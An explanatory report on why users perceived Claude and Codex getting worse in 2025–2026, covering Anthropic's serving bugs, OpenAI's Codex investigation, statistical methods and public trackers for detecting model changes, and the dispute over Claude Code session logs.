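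Users began reporting worse answers from Claude in early August 2025. Anthropic announced a first fault on 29 August. According to the copy of the notice in IsDown's *Outage in Anthropic* (2025), an update to Anthropic's serving software had degraded some of Claude Opus 4.1's answers between 25 and 28 August. Willison, in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, wrote that such complaints are often unfounded, but that this decline was real and lasted 56.5 hours.

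On 9 September, Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) announced two more bugs. On 17 September, the company's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) gave the full explanation and denied that Anthropic ever lowers quality because of demand.

| Bug | Began | Models | Share affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | 5 August | Sonnet 4 | 0.8% of requests at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| Output corruption | 25 August | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | Not published |
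| Top-k | 25 or 26 August (Anthropic gives both dates) | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | Not published |

None of these bugs broke Anthropic's promise to keep a released model's weights fixed, because they were all in the software around the weights.

### Requests sent to the wrong servers

Anthropic had set up some servers for an upcoming version of the service that could take in a million tokens at once. From 5 August, its router sent a small share of ordinary Sonnet 4 requests to these servers, where they got worse answers. Anthropic didn't explain why servers configured for long inputs handled short ones badly.

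On 29 August Anthropic made a routine change to load balancing, which spreads work among servers, and accidentally sent many more requests to the wrong servers. The worst hour was on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during this period had at least one message misrouted. Customers who reached Claude through other companies' clouds were affected much less. The share of requests misrouted peaked at 0.18% on Amazon Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI.

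The routing was also "sticky", meaning that once a request had gone to the wrong server, the user's follow-ups would probably go there too. Suppose 1,000 people each send 50 messages, and the router misdirects 0.8% of them. If it chose a server afresh for every message, the share of people with at least one misrouted message would be

$$1 - 0.992^{50} \approx 33\%$$

and most of them would have only one. If it instead chose once per person and never switched, eight people would have all 50 messages misrouted and the other 992 would have none. The real router fell somewhere between these extremes.

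### Thai in the middle of an English answer

On 25 August Anthropic misconfigured some of the servers that run Claude on TPUs, Google's AI chips. An optimisation meant to speed up the software occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very rare. Someone who asked a question in English might find a Thai greeting in the middle of the answer, and programmers might get code with an obvious syntax error.

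Anthropic undid the change on 2 September. The models and dates match those of the fault it had announced on 29 August, except for the end date for Opus 4. The postmortem says the corruption of that model's answers ended on 28 August, but the 29 August notice says Anthropic was still rolling back the update for it.

### The likeliest word goes missing

The top-k bug affected the step in which Anthropic's software picks the next token. The software considers only the most likely tokens, adding up their probabilities from the highest down until the total reaches a threshold, typically 99% or 99.9%.

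To do this, it has to find the most probable tokens, which takes time because each model is spread across tens of chips or more. Anthropic therefore used *approximate top-k*, a fast routine that finds most of the highest values but may miss a few. In TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, programmers can set a "recall target" for the routine, which its documentation describes as roughly the share of the true top values it should find. Missing a few unlikely tokens does little harm, but on some requests the routine missed the most probable one.

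The trouble went back to December 2024, when Anthropic noticed that its TPU software sometimes dropped the most likely token at temperature 0. Claude's probabilities used a 16-bit number format, but the compiler, which translates code into instructions for the chip, had converted some steps to 32 bits to save time. Suppose the most likely token has a probability of 0.7020. The nearest number in the 16-bit format is 0.703125. If one step records that rounded figure as the maximum and the next looks for a token whose 32-bit probability is at least as high, it will miss the most likely token.

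Anthropic first added a workaround for the mismatch. In August 2025 it rewrote the code to fix the underlying problem and removed the workaround, which no longer seemed necessary. The engineers did not know that the workaround had also been hiding a separate bug in the approximate top-k routine, which returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations.

If the customer-service model described earlier lost its most likely option, looking up the order, then at temperature 1 it would escalate the case 56% of the time, ask a question 39% of the time and deny the refund 5% of the time, up from 2%. Any one of those replies could be mistaken for an ordinary poor answer.

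The bug also appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were switched on. Anthropic confirmed it on Haiku 3.5 and suspected it on Opus 3 because of users' reports. It couldn't reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4, although its notice of 9 September had listed that model as affected by what appears to be the same fault. Anthropic undid the change for all three models and switched to an exact version of top-k after finding that this version was no longer prohibitively slow.

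Bugs like this are not unusual. *Ekka* (2026) examined 70 silent errors in the open-source serving programs vLLM and SGLang and attributed about 19% of them to numerical precision alone, with no mistake in the program's logic.

### Why Anthropic's tests missed the bugs

In early August, the routing bug was too small to stand out. Suppose that 5% of Sonnet 4's normal answers were bad, compared with 50% of its misrouted ones. If $m$ is the misrouted share, the overall rate of bad answers is

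$$(1-m) \times 5\% + m \times 50\%$$

If $m$ is 0.8%, the rate rises from 5% to 5.36%. Testers would need about 60,000 answers from before the bug and 60,000 from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting that rise. Complaints would rise by perhaps 7%, which is easy to mistake for normal variation in user feedback, as Anthropic did. If $m$ is 16%, the rate rises to 12.2%, and 230 answers from each period would be enough.

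The bug's size therefore doesn't explain why Anthropic missed it at the end of August. A likelier reason is that some of its tests didn't take the same path as users' requests. A test that goes straight to a correctly configured server can't detect that the router is sending users' requests to the wrong servers. Anthropic later promised to run quality tests continuously on its "true production systems" to catch mistakes like the routing error.

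Anthropic also said that its evaluations were too noisy and that Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. If Claude writes a line of broken code and then corrects it, a benchmark that checks only the finished program records a success, even though the user saw a strange mistake and had to wait for the fix.

The bugs overlapped, and each had different symptoms and affected different platforms, which made the complaints harder to interpret. Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, but Anthropic didn't immediately connect them to that day's load-balancing change. It had just announced the Opus 4.1 fault, which could have explained them. It marked that incident as resolved within hours, a day before the routing bug peaked.

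Anthropic's privacy rules were another obstacle, because they restrict when engineers can read users' conversations, particularly those that users haven't submitted as feedback. The engineers knew from social media that people were unhappy, but often couldn't see the prompts and answers they needed to reproduce a failure. Users could share a conversation with the `/bug` command in Claude Code or the thumbs-down button in the app. Anthropic credited "detailed community reports" with helping it find the bugs.

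Anthropic caught a later fault much faster. According to another notice copied by IsDown, some of Haiku 4.5's answers got worse on the afternoon of 3 November, and Anthropic deployed a fix about 20 hours later. The notice doesn't give the cause, so the fault may simply have been easier to spot. LeadDev reported more missteps in Claude Code the following spring.

### What outsiders could check

Every percentage in Anthropic's postmortem comes from the company's own logs. The compiler bug is easier to check, because Anthropic published a short piece of code that reproduces it and shared that code with the engineers who developed the routine. Running the code can confirm that the bug existed, but not how many answers it made worse.

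Complaints did increase at about the time of the bug in Claude Opus 4.1. Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou (2026), in *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement*, compared Reddit posts about Anthropic's models before and after the release of Opus 4.1. The share of negative posts rose by 6.4 percentage points, and the share complaining of a decline in performance rose by 6.8 points. They link the increase partly to the bug, though they date it to 28–31 August and Anthropic dated it to 25–28 August.

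The Reddit study measures complaints, not the quality of answers, and Anthropic introduced unpopular weekly usage limits in the same period. Some users also expected a decline before they had seen one. When Opus 4.1 came out, one user predicted that Anthropic would quietly make it worse and advised others to save screenshots as proof.

Another Reddit user complained that Anthropic had closed its incidents while Claude Code was still performing badly. That could well have been true. Anthropic announced on 9 September that it had fixed the routing bug and resolved the incident. But according to the postmortem, the company began deploying the fix on 4 September and didn't finish on its own platform until 16 September. Responding to the notice, the user I Like Kill Nerds complained in *Anthropic finally admits the Claude quality degradation, weeks too late* (2025) that many people had known about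 the problem for weeks.

### OpenAI's search for a fault in Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5-Codex, a model for its Codex agent, on 15 September 2025. Over the following weeks, a growing number of users said that Codex had got worse. People used the word "degrading" for several different problems. In *Codex is rapidly degrading*, an undated thread on OpenAI's forum, one user says Codex was very good in preview but became almost unusable after the full release. Others say it keeps hanging, and one asks if there is an outage.

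OpenAI saw no immediate sign of a decline in its own use of Codex or in its main product metrics, but it assigned a group of engineers to investigate full-time. In *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, published on 31 October 2025, the engineers wrote that they had found no "conclusive large issue" that would explain a consistent decline. Blockchain News' *OpenAI Codex Performance Degradation* incorrectly described the report as evidence of "measurable declines" in accuracy over time.

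The investigators first made all OpenAI employees use the same set-up as customers, and improved the `/feedback` command so that they could trace a reported conversation to the exact hardware that had handled it. They were soon sorting more than 100 reports a day. They also removed over 60 feature flags, the switches that turn individual changes on and off, to reduce the number of possible causes. Then they tested one hypothesis after another.

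| Suspected cause | What OpenAI found | Estimated size |
|---|---|---|
| Older hardware | Slightly worse performance | Not published |
| Compaction (summarising long conversations) | Worse performance with more compactions | Not published |
| Failed file edits | Codex sometimes deleted a file and created it again | Rare, no figure |
| Timeouts | Codex sometimes retried a task with ever longer time limits | A few example sessions |
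| Constrained sampling | A bug made Codex switch languages in mid-sentence | Under 0.25% of sessions |
| Changes to the API | Two extra newline characters in each request | No effect on performance |
| Web search | No contribution to a decline | None |
| Two months of prompt changes | No contribution to a decline | None |
| Errors in setting the working directory | No change in how common they were | None |
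| Delays in OpenAI's own systems | Slower authentication than expected | Up to 50 milliseconds per request |

The engineers gathered evidence on hardware by testing each type of machine and by training statistical models to predict whether people would keep using Codex, based on details such as their hardware, operating system and subscription. The models can't establish a cause by themselves, since people may stop using Codex for many reasons, but they gave some support to the tests. OpenAI removed the older machines.

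*Constrained sampling* prevents a model from choosing tokens that would break a required format. A bug in OpenAI's version produced token sequences unlike those in the model's training data, and in one example Codex switched from English to Korean halfway through a code explanation. Claude's stray Thai came from a different fault but looked much the same to users, so a screenshot of either would have shown that something was wrong but not identified the cause.

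### Long conversations and complicated set-ups

One of the confirmed causes, compaction, is an intended feature of Codex. When a conversation has nearly filled the context window, Codex asks the model to summarise it, clears the window and continues from the summary. This lets the user keep working, but the model loses anything the summary omits. After several compactions, the model may be working from a summary of a summary. OpenAI changed Codex to avoid this and added a warning that long conversations can make it less accurate.

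The engineers found that a growing share of sessions used compaction. They also wrote that the number of tokens per session had held fairly steady over the previous several weeks. This is puzzling because Codex compacts automatically only when the context window is nearly full. The report doesn't explain the discrepancy, but the two observations may cover different periods, or more people may have been compacting by hand.

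Later research partly supports OpenAI's finding. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) tested how well a newer model, GPT-5.3-Codex, could reproduce the results of research papers. It scored about 0.60 when the harness compacted at 260,000 tokens or more, and 0.38 when it compacted at 160,000. Two models with million-token windows showed no such drop. The test used only three papers, with two runs each, and a different harness from OpenAI's.

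Their other results suggest how a company's benchmarks could miss the problem. In a programming test with three rules against cheating, the first summary left out about one rule on average. In real users' sessions, compaction lost instructions about how to work or what not to touch around six times as often as descriptions of what to build. A model can usually recover the state of a project by rereading the project's files, so benchmark scores may hardly change even if the model loses a user's early instruction, such as "don't edit this folder".

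Compaction probably didn't affect most people directly. *TraceLab* (2026) analysed later coding sessions and found at least one compaction in 18.4% of its 1,589 Codex sessions and 4.5% of its Claude sessions. If the share was similar in autumn 2025, more than four in five Codex sessions had no compaction.

OpenAI also found that people were connecting Codex to more outside tools. Based on its tests, it recommended simpler set-ups, but it did not estimate how much the extra tools had hurt performance.

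### Three bugs or many small causes

Anthropic's explanation is fairly simple because its bugs began with particular changes on known dates. OpenAI's combines small faults, changes in how people used Codex, and tendencies of the model itself. Both accounts are self-reports. Each company published the share of requests or sessions affected for only one fault, and the two shares aren't directly comparable because Anthropic counted requests and OpenAI counted sessions. Neither company said how much worse the affected answers were, so it is impossible to work out what proportion of the complaints the faults explain.

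OpenAI's conclusion also doesn't rule out a decline in Codex. Several small problems could add up to a noticeable one for someone who had long conversations, used many tools and whose requests happened to go to a worse server. The engineers also removed dozens of feature flags while they investigated, which might have fixed a problem they never identified.

They did miss at least one fault. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, a programmer known as johnzfitch traced it to a security measure in version 0.43 of OpenAI's Codex command-line program, released on 1 October. The measure deleted settings that tell other programs where to find their software libraries. A user's program run by Codex might then fail to find a fast mathematics library and use a slow one without warning. In johnzfitch's test, a calculation that should have taken 0.24 seconds took 2.7 seconds.

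He reported the fault on 8 January 2026, and OpenAI approved a fix the next day. In its note on the change, *fix: remove existing process hardening from Codex CLI*, OpenAI accepted that deleting the settings could cause "significant performance issues".

OpenAI's investigators had tested every version of the program from 0.40 onwards, including the faulty one, without noticing the fault. It appeared only on computers with certain set-ups, so tests on a standard machine would probably have run normally. Nobody has published a count of the users affected. The fault can't explain complaints from September. It slowed down users' own programs but didn't directly make the model's answers worse.

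The slowdown could, however, account for some of the timeouts. A program that runs eleven times slower than usual may well exceed its time limit, and Codex might then retry with a longer one. OpenAI's engineers had seen Codex do this in a few of the sessions that users sent in, and attributed it to the model's persistence.

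## Testing from outside whether a model has changed

Anthropic and OpenAI used private records to investigate the complaints of autumn 2025. Outsiders can only send prompts and examine the responses. Because even an unchanged model gives different answers to the same prompt, outsiders need statistics to tell a changed model from an unlucky sample.

### Comparing two batches of answers

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) proposed a test that needs only a model's text output. The tester sends the same prompts to a service and to a trusted copy of the model, or to one service at two times, and collects two sets of answers, with several answers to each prompt in each set. If both sets come from the same model, answers from different sets should resemble each other as much as answers within one set do.

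To measure resemblance, the test counts the positions at which two answers to a prompt have the same token. It then calculates

$$D = \text{matches within batch 1} + \text{matches within batch 2} - 2 \times \text{matches between batches}$$

where each term is an average over pairs of answers. Suppose answers match at 12 positions within the first batch, 14 within the second and 10 between the two. Then $D = 12 + 14 - 20 = 6$. To find out whether 6 is unusual, the tester shuffles all the answers into two random batches, recalculates $D$, and repeats this many times. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a value of 6 or more, the tester concludes that the models differ.

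Gao and colleagues tried this on open models they had altered themselves, using 25 prompts and about ten answers to each. Some alterations added a hidden watermark to the text, and others quantised the model, which means storing its weights with fewer digits to save memory. The test's median power, or chance of detecting a real change, was 77.4%, though it was much weaker at telling 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones. In a harder version that compared characters, the test still detected a completely different model every time, except when both models belonged to Meta's Llama family.

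In summer 2024 they tested 31 commercial *endpoints* (an endpoint is one model as offered by one provider) that served Llama models. Each audit cost less than $1. Eleven endpoints gave answers that differed from those produced by Meta's published weights. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and its version of one small Llama model differed from the original about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did. Together AI's endpoints passed every test, and the researchers disclosed that Liang co-founded the company. They also released their code and data.

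A failed test shows a difference, but not necessarily that the model got worse. On a set of coding problems, the distance between two endpoints' answers accounted for only about 39% of the variation in the difference between their accuracy scores.

In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) found the test less effective. On smaller models, it detected quantisation less than 20% of the time. On larger ones, it did no better than chance when only a fifth of the answers came from the quantised version. This matters because real faults often affect a minority of requests, as Claude's routing bug did. Cai and colleagues also warn that different serving software can make two copies of the same model look different. Some of the eleven failures may therefore have had a harmless cause.

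*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes another test that requires a genuine local copy of the model. For each prompt, the test compares one answer from the service with many from the local copy, typically 100 according to *DiFR* (2025). The test works for open models but not for GPT or Claude, whose weights are secret. For those models, the only available reference is the service's own earlier answers, if someone saved them.

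### Tracking token probabilities

Some services report the probabilities of the most likely tokens along with the text, and these are far more informative than the text alone. If the probability of a model's top token falls from 90% to 88%, ten sampled answers will almost certainly not reveal the change, but the reported probabilities may show it immediately.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, reduced the test to almost nothing. They send the letter "x", ask for a single token, and record the logarithms of the reported probabilities. Rounding noise makes these numbers wobble even if the model stays the same. The test therefore averages each token's value over several requests before comparing two periods:

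$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left|\bar{a}_i^{\text{before}} - \bar{a}_i^{\text{after}}\right|$$

Here $\bar{a}_i$ is the average log probability of token $i$, and $n$ is the number of tokens. Shuffling the requests again shows how large $S$ gets by chance.

To compare methods, the researchers altered each of five open models in 58 ways, including some tiny changes. They scored each method by the chance that it would rate an altered model as more suspicious than an unaltered one, so random guessing would score 0.5.

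| Method | Score | Cost of hourly testing for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| 100 algebra questions from a benchmark | 0.878 | $332 |
| Gao and colleagues' test | 0.670 | $146 |

The costs assume GPT-4.1's prices. The margins of error for the top two scores overlap, so the method's advantage over the algebra questions may be mostly that it costs less. The method could detect as little as one step of fine-tuning on a single example.

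But few services report these probabilities. OpenRouter is a gateway to many providers, and only 23% of the endpoints that the researchers could reach through it reported them. According to Cai and colleagues, Anthropic didn't offer them in March 2025, so users who suspected that Claude had got worse that summer probably couldn't have used this method.

In 2025 the researchers monitored 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. Of these, 34 affected open models, which many companies host. They found none on OpenAI's own 19 endpoints, which they watched for a combined 6.9 years. At the average rate for all providers, they would have expected about six, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But they counted only large, abrupt shifts, at least 12 standard deviations above an endpoint's usual variation, and could have missed smaller changes.

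Not every detected change would have mattered to users. At the provider Chutes, for example, the probabilities stayed the same and only the tokens attached to them changed, probably because of a superficial change to the software that converts tokens into text.

### Prompts with two equally likely answers

A follow-up by Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, gets similar sensitivity from text alone. It relies on prompts for which two tokens are almost tied as the first word of the answer. If their scores differ by $\Delta$ and no other token is close, the model picks the higher-scoring one with probability

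$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\Delta/T}}$$

where $T$ is the temperature. Suppose the two are exactly tied, and a slight change to the model opens a gap of 0.05. At temperature 1, $p$ rises from 50% to about 51%, which would take thousands of answers to notice. At temperature 0.01, it jumps from 50% to 99.3%. A prompt whose favourite was already ahead by 2 would produce the same token before and after the change.

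Such prompts are common. The researchers sent very short prompts three times each at temperature 0, kept those that got more than one answer, and found at least one on 78% of 131 endpoints. For monitoring, they sent up to five of these prompts three times each. If the model hasn't changed, a prompt with a fifty-fifty split will still give the same answer three times in a row a quarter of the time, so that result from one prompt is weak evidence of a change. All five such prompts would do so only about once in a thousand checks.

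At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly monitoring costs $2.20 a year and scores 0.90 on an expanded set of altered models. The closest older text-only method scores 0.88 and costs $67.

The researchers also checked 53 commercial endpoints daily for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. One of these changes matched an entry in Together AI's public changelog. On 29 January 2026 the company had redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a different one with 14 billion.

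### Repeating a benchmark

None of these methods can show whether a changed model is worse. A tester can show that only by using tasks with right answers and repeating them often enough to distinguish a decline from chance variation.

Suppose a tracker gives a model 50 tasks a day and the model normally solves 60% of them. If each day's tasks are a fresh random selection, the 95% interval for the daily score is

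$$60\% \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{50}} \approx 60\% \pm 14 \text{ points}$$

A score of 48% one day and 70% the next is therefore compatible with no change at all. Pooling several days helps a great deal:

| Tasks | Margin | Chance of detecting a fall to 55% | Chance of detecting a fall to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (one day) | ±13.6 points | 11% | 31% |
| 350 (one week) | ±5.1 points | 48% | 97% |
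| 1,400 (four weeks) | ±2.6 points | 97% | over 99% |

Testing every day creates a second problem. A test at the 5% level raises a false alarm on 5% of days when nothing has changed, which comes to

$$365 \times 0.05 \approx 18$$

false alarms a year. About nine of them will look like declines and the other nine like improvements. Someone who follows five unchanged models should expect about 46 apparent declines a year, and people are more likely to share those than the hundreds of ordinary days. A stricter threshold could reduce the chance of any false alarm in a year to 5% for each model, but the daily score would then have to move by about 26 points to trigger one.

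Most trackers repeat the same tasks, which makes the daily score steadier than the formula suggests. If the model always solves 25 of the 50 tasks, never solves 15, and has an even chance on each of the other ten, its average is still 60%, but the 95% interval shrinks to about ±6 points. With a threshold of 14 points, this tracker would never raise a false alarm, but it would also miss most moderate declines. It could do better by estimating the noise from repeated runs of its own tasks, though testing at the 5% level every day would again produce roughly 18 false alarms a year.

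Benchmarks can also miss real changes. Cai and colleagues found that a large Llama model scored 78.2% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, and its quantised version scored 77.8%. This small difference is reassuring if users mostly ask similar questions. But a smaller Llama model fell from 20.4% to 15.2% on maths problems when quantised, so whether a benchmark detects a change depends partly on its tasks.

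Cost limits how many tasks a tracker can run. In their 2025 study, Chauvin and colleagues mention DailyBench, which tested five models four times a day. It cost $5 a day and stopped after 40 days.

### Public trackers

Several websites now publish repeated tests for people who wonder whether a company has "nerfed" (deliberately weakened) a model. MarginLab, which describes itself as independent of the AI companies, runs Claude Code every day on a selection of programming tasks from the benchmark SWE-Bench-Pro. Feedbagel's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro* quotes MarginLab's policy of always using the latest release of Claude Code. This keeps the test close to what programmers use, but a lower score could come from either the model or a new version of Claude Code.

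MarginLab combines its daily results into weekly and monthly ones. According to *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*, a change must be about 13.8 points to be statistically significant with 50 tasks, 4.8 with 350 and 2.3 with 1,400. These thresholds are close to the margins in the table above. MarginLab also records running time, tool calls and tokens, which could show that an agent is doing more work for the same score.

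*Did They Nerf Claude?* asks 50 expert-level science questions twice a day, also through Claude Code, on an ordinary subscription. Its maintainer removed 27 results from the history. Six came from early runs with 200 questions, and 21 from runs that hit the subscription's usage limit or suffered partial server failures. Removing them makes sense for measuring the quality of complete answers, but the graph leaves out some of the bad days users had. Science questions are also a poor guide to how well Claude Code edits a large project.

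Every hour, the tracker aistupidlevel.info runs two fixed tests and compares the results with the previous week's. It records an incident only if the fall is both large and statistically significant. Without the size requirement, an hourly test at the 5% level would raise about 438 false alarms a year. For slower declines, the tracker applies the Page-Hinkley method to daily results, which adds up how far each result falls below the running average, minus a small allowance, and raises an alarm when the total grows too large. A model that scores three points low every day can eventually trigger it, even if no single day looks unusual.

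The site also offers to email users when a model's coding score falls five points in a week. With 350 randomly chosen tasks a week, chance alone could explain a fall of up to about that size.

### Why an Arena rating can fall

In May 2026 programmers argued online about a chart of ratings from Arena, a site where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The chart's presentation suggested that models were getting worse after release. Critics replied that a model's rating can fall simply because better models have joined.

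Arena-style ratings measure how often a model beats its rivals. In the Elo system, which chess players also use, the expected share of wins for model A against model B is

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

where $R_A$ and $R_B$ are their ratings. Suppose an old model has a rating of 1,000. A stronger newcomer also starts at 1,000, though its results will eventually earn it 1,200. The system expects the old model to win half of their contests, but it wins only 24%. If each contest can move a rating by up to 16 points, the old model loses an average of

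$$16 \times (0.50 - 0.24) \approx 4 \text{ points}$$

per contest at first, even though its answers are as good as ever.

A site that recalculates all its ratings together can produce the same effect if it keeps their average fixed. If three models are rated 900, 1,000 and 1,100, and a fourth that belongs at 1,300 is added, the site has to subtract 75 points from every model to bring the average back to 1,000. The three old models would still beat one another as often as before.

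Whether better rivals lower a model's rating depends on how the site sets its scale, so a falling rating alone doesn't show whether the model got worse or its rivals improved. A fairer check would compare the model repeatedly with one open model whose weights the tester keeps on a private computer. If the tested model's share of wins fell on the same prompts, with the same judges, new rivals couldn't be the explanation.

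### What outside tests miss

The cheapest tests use an API, and their results don't necessarily apply to a chatbot app from the same company. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine AI companies' public documents. None of the seven companies that ran both an API and a chatbot disclosed which dated snapshot the chatbot was using. Showing that an API snapshot has stayed the same for months therefore doesn't show whether the model in the app has changed.

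Some companies also discourage testing. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine companies restricted benchmarking in their terms, although only Cohere did so explicitly. The other five prohibited using the service to develop competing products, which a company might interpret to include benchmarking.

A harness can change while the API stays the same. Anthropic traced the complaints of spring 2026 to Claude Code and two related products, and said that the API had not been affected. If that is right, no test of the API could have found the faults. Trackers that run Claude Code can detect such faults, but only those that appear under the settings they use. A tracker that always sets the reasoning effort to "high" won't detect that the default has dropped to "medium".

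Services may also treat some prompts differently from others. In 2026, professional testers of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 couldn't readily tell whether they were getting the full model or a lesser one under the same name, according to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*. On one programming benchmark, the service fell back to the lesser model 100% of the time. A test that sends only the letter "x" might never trigger such a fallback. Cai and colleagues point out that a dishonest provider could exploit the same weakness by recognising well-known test questions and sending only those to the genuine model.

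Rare faults are hard to catch too. When Claude's routing bug affected 0.8% of requests, someone sending one request an hour would have reached a wrong server about once every five days, and averaging over a day's requests would have hidden most of the difference. Short tests also can't detect problems that develop over long sessions, such as instructions lost through compaction. A change that makes answers shorter might leave the first token unchanged.

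These tests can't show why a service changed. New weights, a different chip and an edited system prompt can all shift the same probabilities, whether or not the company intended it. In summer 2025, Chauvin's team asked four providers about suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks didn't reply. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it made changes regularly.

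## Spring 2026: the dispute over Claude Code

Claude Code users had better evidence than most people who suspect that a model has declined, because the program saves a log of each session on the user's computer. On 2 April 2026 Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in the AI group of the chip maker AMD, posted an analysis of such logs on GitHub and argued that Claude Code could no longer be trusted with complex engineering. VentureBeat reported that the analysis covered 6,852 session files, which contained 234,760 tool calls (requests to read a file, edit one or run a program) and 17,871 blocks of *thinking*, the reasoning a model writes before it acts.

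TechRadar quotes Laurenzo as writing that every senior engineer on her team had described similar experiences. But the logs seem to have come from one programmer. In *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, benvanik (2026) posted a long text with the same totals, which Claude had written from benvanik's own sessions.

### What the logs show

Claude's way of working changed a great deal between late January and late March.

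| Measure | 30 January–12 February | 13 February–7 March | 8–23 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files read per file edited | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to a file Claude hadn't recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| Phrases such as "oh wait", per 1,000 tool calls | 8.2 | 15.9 | 21.0 |
| Interruptions by the user, per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

The first two rows are the most convincing because they are counts of actions and don't depend on anyone's opinion of the code. When Claude edited a file without reading it, Claude sometimes put new code between a function and the comment describing it.

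But the baseline is weak. The 72 unread edits in the first period make up 6.2% of its total, so Claude made only about 1,160 edits then, compared with about 15,000 in the third period. Reads per edit also fell steeply within the supposedly good period, from 21.8 in the first three days to 6.3 the following week. The kind of work may explain part of this, since unfamiliar code requires more reading. In early March the programmer also went from running one to three sessions at once to five to ten or more, across ten projects.

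Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February, so the earliest sessions must have used an older model. The analysis doesn't separate its results by model, so some of the change could come from a difference between two models rather than a decline in one.

TechRadar repeated one of the more dramatic figures, which came from a script meant to stop Claude from giving up early. When Claude used a phrase such as "good stopping point", the script told it to carry on. This happened 173 times after 8 March and never before. But benvanik wrote the script in response to this behaviour and added each phrase after a particular incident. Unless he searched his older sessions for the same phrases, which the text doesn't mention, the zero shows only that he hadn't needed the script yet. The 173 is also uncertain, because the daily counts add up to 176 and the counts by category to 149.

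The text gives an eightyfold rise in requests to Anthropic's servers, from 1,498 in February to 119,341 in March. That can't be right either, because the programmer entered 5,608 prompts in February, and a prompt normally causes at least one request. The February count must be missing most of the requests.

### The objection about hidden thinking

Laurenzo's analysis linked the decline to a change that hid Claude's thinking from users. The logs contain all the thinking until 4 March and none of it from 12 March onward.

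Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code and posts on Hacker News as bcherny, replied that this change affected only the display. He wrote that Claude was still thinking but that the local logs no longer included the text of its thinking, so a model analysing them might conclude that Claude hadn't done any.

This objection is less serious because the analysis estimated the length of each block from its *signature*, a string of characters that stays in the log when the thinking is hidden, rather than from the saved text. In 7,146 blocks that had both the thinking text and a signature, the correlation between the two lengths was 0.971, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship.

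| Period | Estimated median length of thinking | Thinking in the logs |
|---|---|---|
| 30 January–8 February | 2,200 characters | All |
| Late February | 720 | All |
| 1–5 March | 560 | Nearly all |
| From 12 March | 600 | None |

The last figure is the least certain, because nobody outside Anthropic could check whether signatures still tracked the thinking once it was hidden. But the fall happened while the thinking was still visible, so hiding it can't have distorted that part of the analysis. The timing is also evidence against Laurenzo's explanation, because Claude was already thinking less before Anthropic began to hide anything.

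The estimated length of Claude's thinking fell by 67%, to 720 characters. On 7 April, according to VentureBeat, a developer called Om Patel posted that someone had "actually measured" how much "dumber" Claude had become, and that the answer was 67%. He was almost certainly repeating this estimate, which measures the length of Claude's thinking, not its intelligence.

Cherny accepted that Claude might be thinking less and gave two possible reasons. Since 9 February, Opus 4.6 had used *adaptive thinking*, in which the model itself determines how long it thinks. Since 3 March, Claude Code's default effort level had been medium. Cherny pointed out that users had received a notice of the second change that let them opt out. One user replied that he hadn't known about it until the quality of the output "nosedived", and that he had lost perhaps a day's work.

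Some users suspected that Claude thought less when Anthropic's servers were busy. The apparent evidence for this in the analysis depends on two hours of the day with little data. The gap between the best and worst hours grew from 2.6-fold before 8 March to 8.8-fold afterwards, but the two best hours after that date contain just 13 and 50 blocks of thinking, out of more than 10,000. Without those two hours, the gap is still 2.6-fold.

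### Six tasks or thirty

On 12 April BridgeMind, which runs the BridgeBench benchmark, published what looked like simpler proof that the model had got worse. Its post, quoted by BeInCrypto, began "CLAUDE OPUS 4.6 IS NERFED". BridgeMind reported that in a week the model's accuracy on a test for made-up information had fallen from 83.3% to 68.3%, and its rank from second to tenth.

Paul Calcraft, a software and AI researcher, called this "incredibly bad science". The first score came from six tasks and the second from 30. On the six tasks in both runs, Claude scored 87.6% the first time and 85.4% the second. BridgeMind's post soon carried a community note with the same objection.

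A fall of 2.2 points averaged over six tasks is about 13 points in total, so one slightly worse answer could account for all of it. Calcraft found that a single fabrication caused most of the difference, and BridgeMind had not repeated the test. When bratao (2026) shared the claim on Hacker News in *Claude Opus 4.6 accuracy on BridgeBench hallucination test drops*, a reader also noticed that the benchmark's website didn't show how many runs each score was based on.

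If the two men's figures are on the same scale and every task counts equally, Claude averaged about 64% on the 24 new tasks. These were therefore harder for it, and adding them would have lowered even an unchanged model's score. The scales may differ somewhat, because the earlier score on the same six tasks is 83.3% in BridgeMind's post and 87.6% in Calcraft's, but that doesn't make a score on six tasks comparable with one on 30.

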